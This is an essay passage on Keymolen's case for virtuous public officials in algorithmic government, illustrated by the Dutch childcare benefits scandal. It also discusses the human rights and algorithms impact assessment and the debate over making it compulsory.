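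Keymolen wants government professionals to be bold enough to take part in developing a system from its first stages, with attention to its effects on society, rather than wait for the damage to appear. Technology includes some people and excludes others, so she regards decisions about how it operates as political decisions that belong to parliament, ministries, regulators and policymakers as well as the companies that build it. Boldness also includes telling superiors when a system has unwanted effects.

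Each virtue guards against mistakes that the other alone could lead to. An official who was only modest might leave everything to the engineers, who seem to know more, while one who was only bold might launch an ambitious system and ignore the complaints. In the benefits case, a modest caseworker would have treated a high score as a reason to look at the file, and would not have read more into a missing signature. A bold one would have asked why nationality was in the model. Keymolen does not describe the virtues in this much detail. She calls her description a first start and expects people in different jobs to practise them differently.

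But the caseworker could not have asked about nationality without knowing that the model used it. Keymolen recognises that professionals can hardly put their virtues into practice while a system is a black box, so she argues that the law has to create the conditions for doing so. It should make systems transparent and give people ways to participate, including continuous public consultation and personal contact between government and citizens. It should also protect whistleblowers, because people can more easily challenge those in power if they will not lose their jobs over it.

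### When the institution is at fault

The benefits scandal suggests that all this may be too much to expect of individual officials. Amnesty International lists whistleblowers, lawyers, journalists, politicians and the National Ombudsman among those who raised the alarm, but the authorities failed to act, so protecting whistleblowers does not ensure that anyone listens to them. The pressure to recover costs was an even bigger problem. The tax authorities measured their success by the sums they recovered, and a caseworker who gave parents the benefit of the doubt would have reduced those sums.

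Keymolen has an answer to part of this. She treats virtue as an addition to robust law and working oversight, which she considers necessary but not sufficient. Somebody has to apply every rule, and the problems she describes will remain "even when an adequate regulatory framework is up and running". This is convincing where the framework is adequate, but less so where the institution itself rewards the wrong behaviour, as the Dutch tax authorities did. In her article on technology companies, Keymolen thought it unfair to leave responsibility with employees and demanded commitment from the whole company. Her reply to Yeung, which is only a few pages long, makes no equally developed demand on public authorities, although one is needed there at least as much.

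*New public law in response to new public analytics* (2022), another reply to Yeung, looks for the remedy in administrative law, which governs how authorities treat citizens. The general principles of administrative law can cover automated decisions up to a point, but beyond that lawyers may have to rethink them. A court can apply these principles even to an office where nobody is virtuous, but usually only after someone has been harmed and managed to bring a case. If officials had the virtues Keymolen describes, those virtues would take effect before a case reached court.

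Her later work spreads the responsibility more widely. In *Public Governance and Emerging Technologies*, a collection they edited in 2025, Goossens, Keymolen and Stanojević say that success with these technologies depends largely on choices made by public administrators, legislatures, regulators and technology companies. They want authorities to comply with the law in a way that puts the citizen's perspective first. By that standard, the tax authorities should have asked what a parent would need in order to understand and contest a decision. In the opening chapter, *Governance by technology, governance of technology*, Stanojević, Goossens and Keymolen (2025) distinguish using technology to govern from regulating that technology. They treat public values and trust as ideals that should guide both legislation and public governance, so complying with existing rules is not enough. If the rules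 let an authority ruin a family over a signature, the legislature has to change them.

Trust is a risky ideal for a government to pursue, because a government can win trust without deserving it. Yeung cites advice from the consultancy McKinsey that "delightful" and "seamless" online services will increase trust in a government's digital brand. A parent could enjoy using the benefits website and still not know why her payments had stopped. Keymolen distinguishes designing for trust from designing for trustworthiness, which suggests that she and her co-authors mean trust that the government has earned.

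### The human rights assessment

The Netherlands already has an instrument that could put some of this into practice, the human rights and algorithms impact assessment (IAMA). In her article on companies, Keymolen gave it as an example of combining ethics with enforcement. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the Interior Ministry in 2021. It is a guide for a structured conversation among people from different disciplines who build or use an algorithm. In the first version, which Hooghiemstra & Partners evaluated for the ministry, they discuss why the authority wants the algorithm, what it consists of and how the authority will use it, and then assess its effect on human rights.

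In March 2022 the members of parliament Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022) asked the government, in *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, to make the assessment compulsory before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication where possible. The House of Representatives adopted the motion in early April, as Utrecht University's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022) announced, but it was a request to the government and did not itself create a legal duty. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the House also backed a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz on new high-risk algorithms in central government. She proposed it because departments were making little use of either the assessment or the public register of algorithms.

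More than three years after the first motion, the assessment was still not generally binding. In a letter of December 2025, published in the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025), State Secretary Van Marum told the Dutch Senate that the ministry recommended the assessment and encouraged authorities to publish the results. Central government had agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, but departments could use this assessment or a comparable one. Van Marum was considering whether to make an assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm, and promised the Senate an answer before the end of 2026. He also expected the AI Act to require users of new high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights from August 2026, but the EU later postponed the high-risk rules.

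Gerards, Muis and colleagues have published an improved second version of the assessment, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), which authorities can also apply to algorithms that are not AI. This matters because a simple rule-based system can do as much damage as a self-learning one. The new version is simpler, comes with separate guidance and marks the questions that relate to the AI Act. Digital Government's announcement, *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), stresses that the assessment is meant for dialogue and is not "a simple checklist".

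That conversation would be harder to maintain if the assessment became compulsory, since officials might then fill it in with the check-box mentality that Keymolen fears. But it protects nobody if departments skip it, and the low take-up suggests that many did. Compulsory publication would help with both problems, because journalists, lawyers and the people affected could see whether an authority had done the assessment properly. The tax authorities made no human rights assessment before they used their model, and they would have found it hard to defend the nationality question in a public document. An assessment of the algorithm might still have missed the pressure to recover costs, which came from the fraud policy around it.
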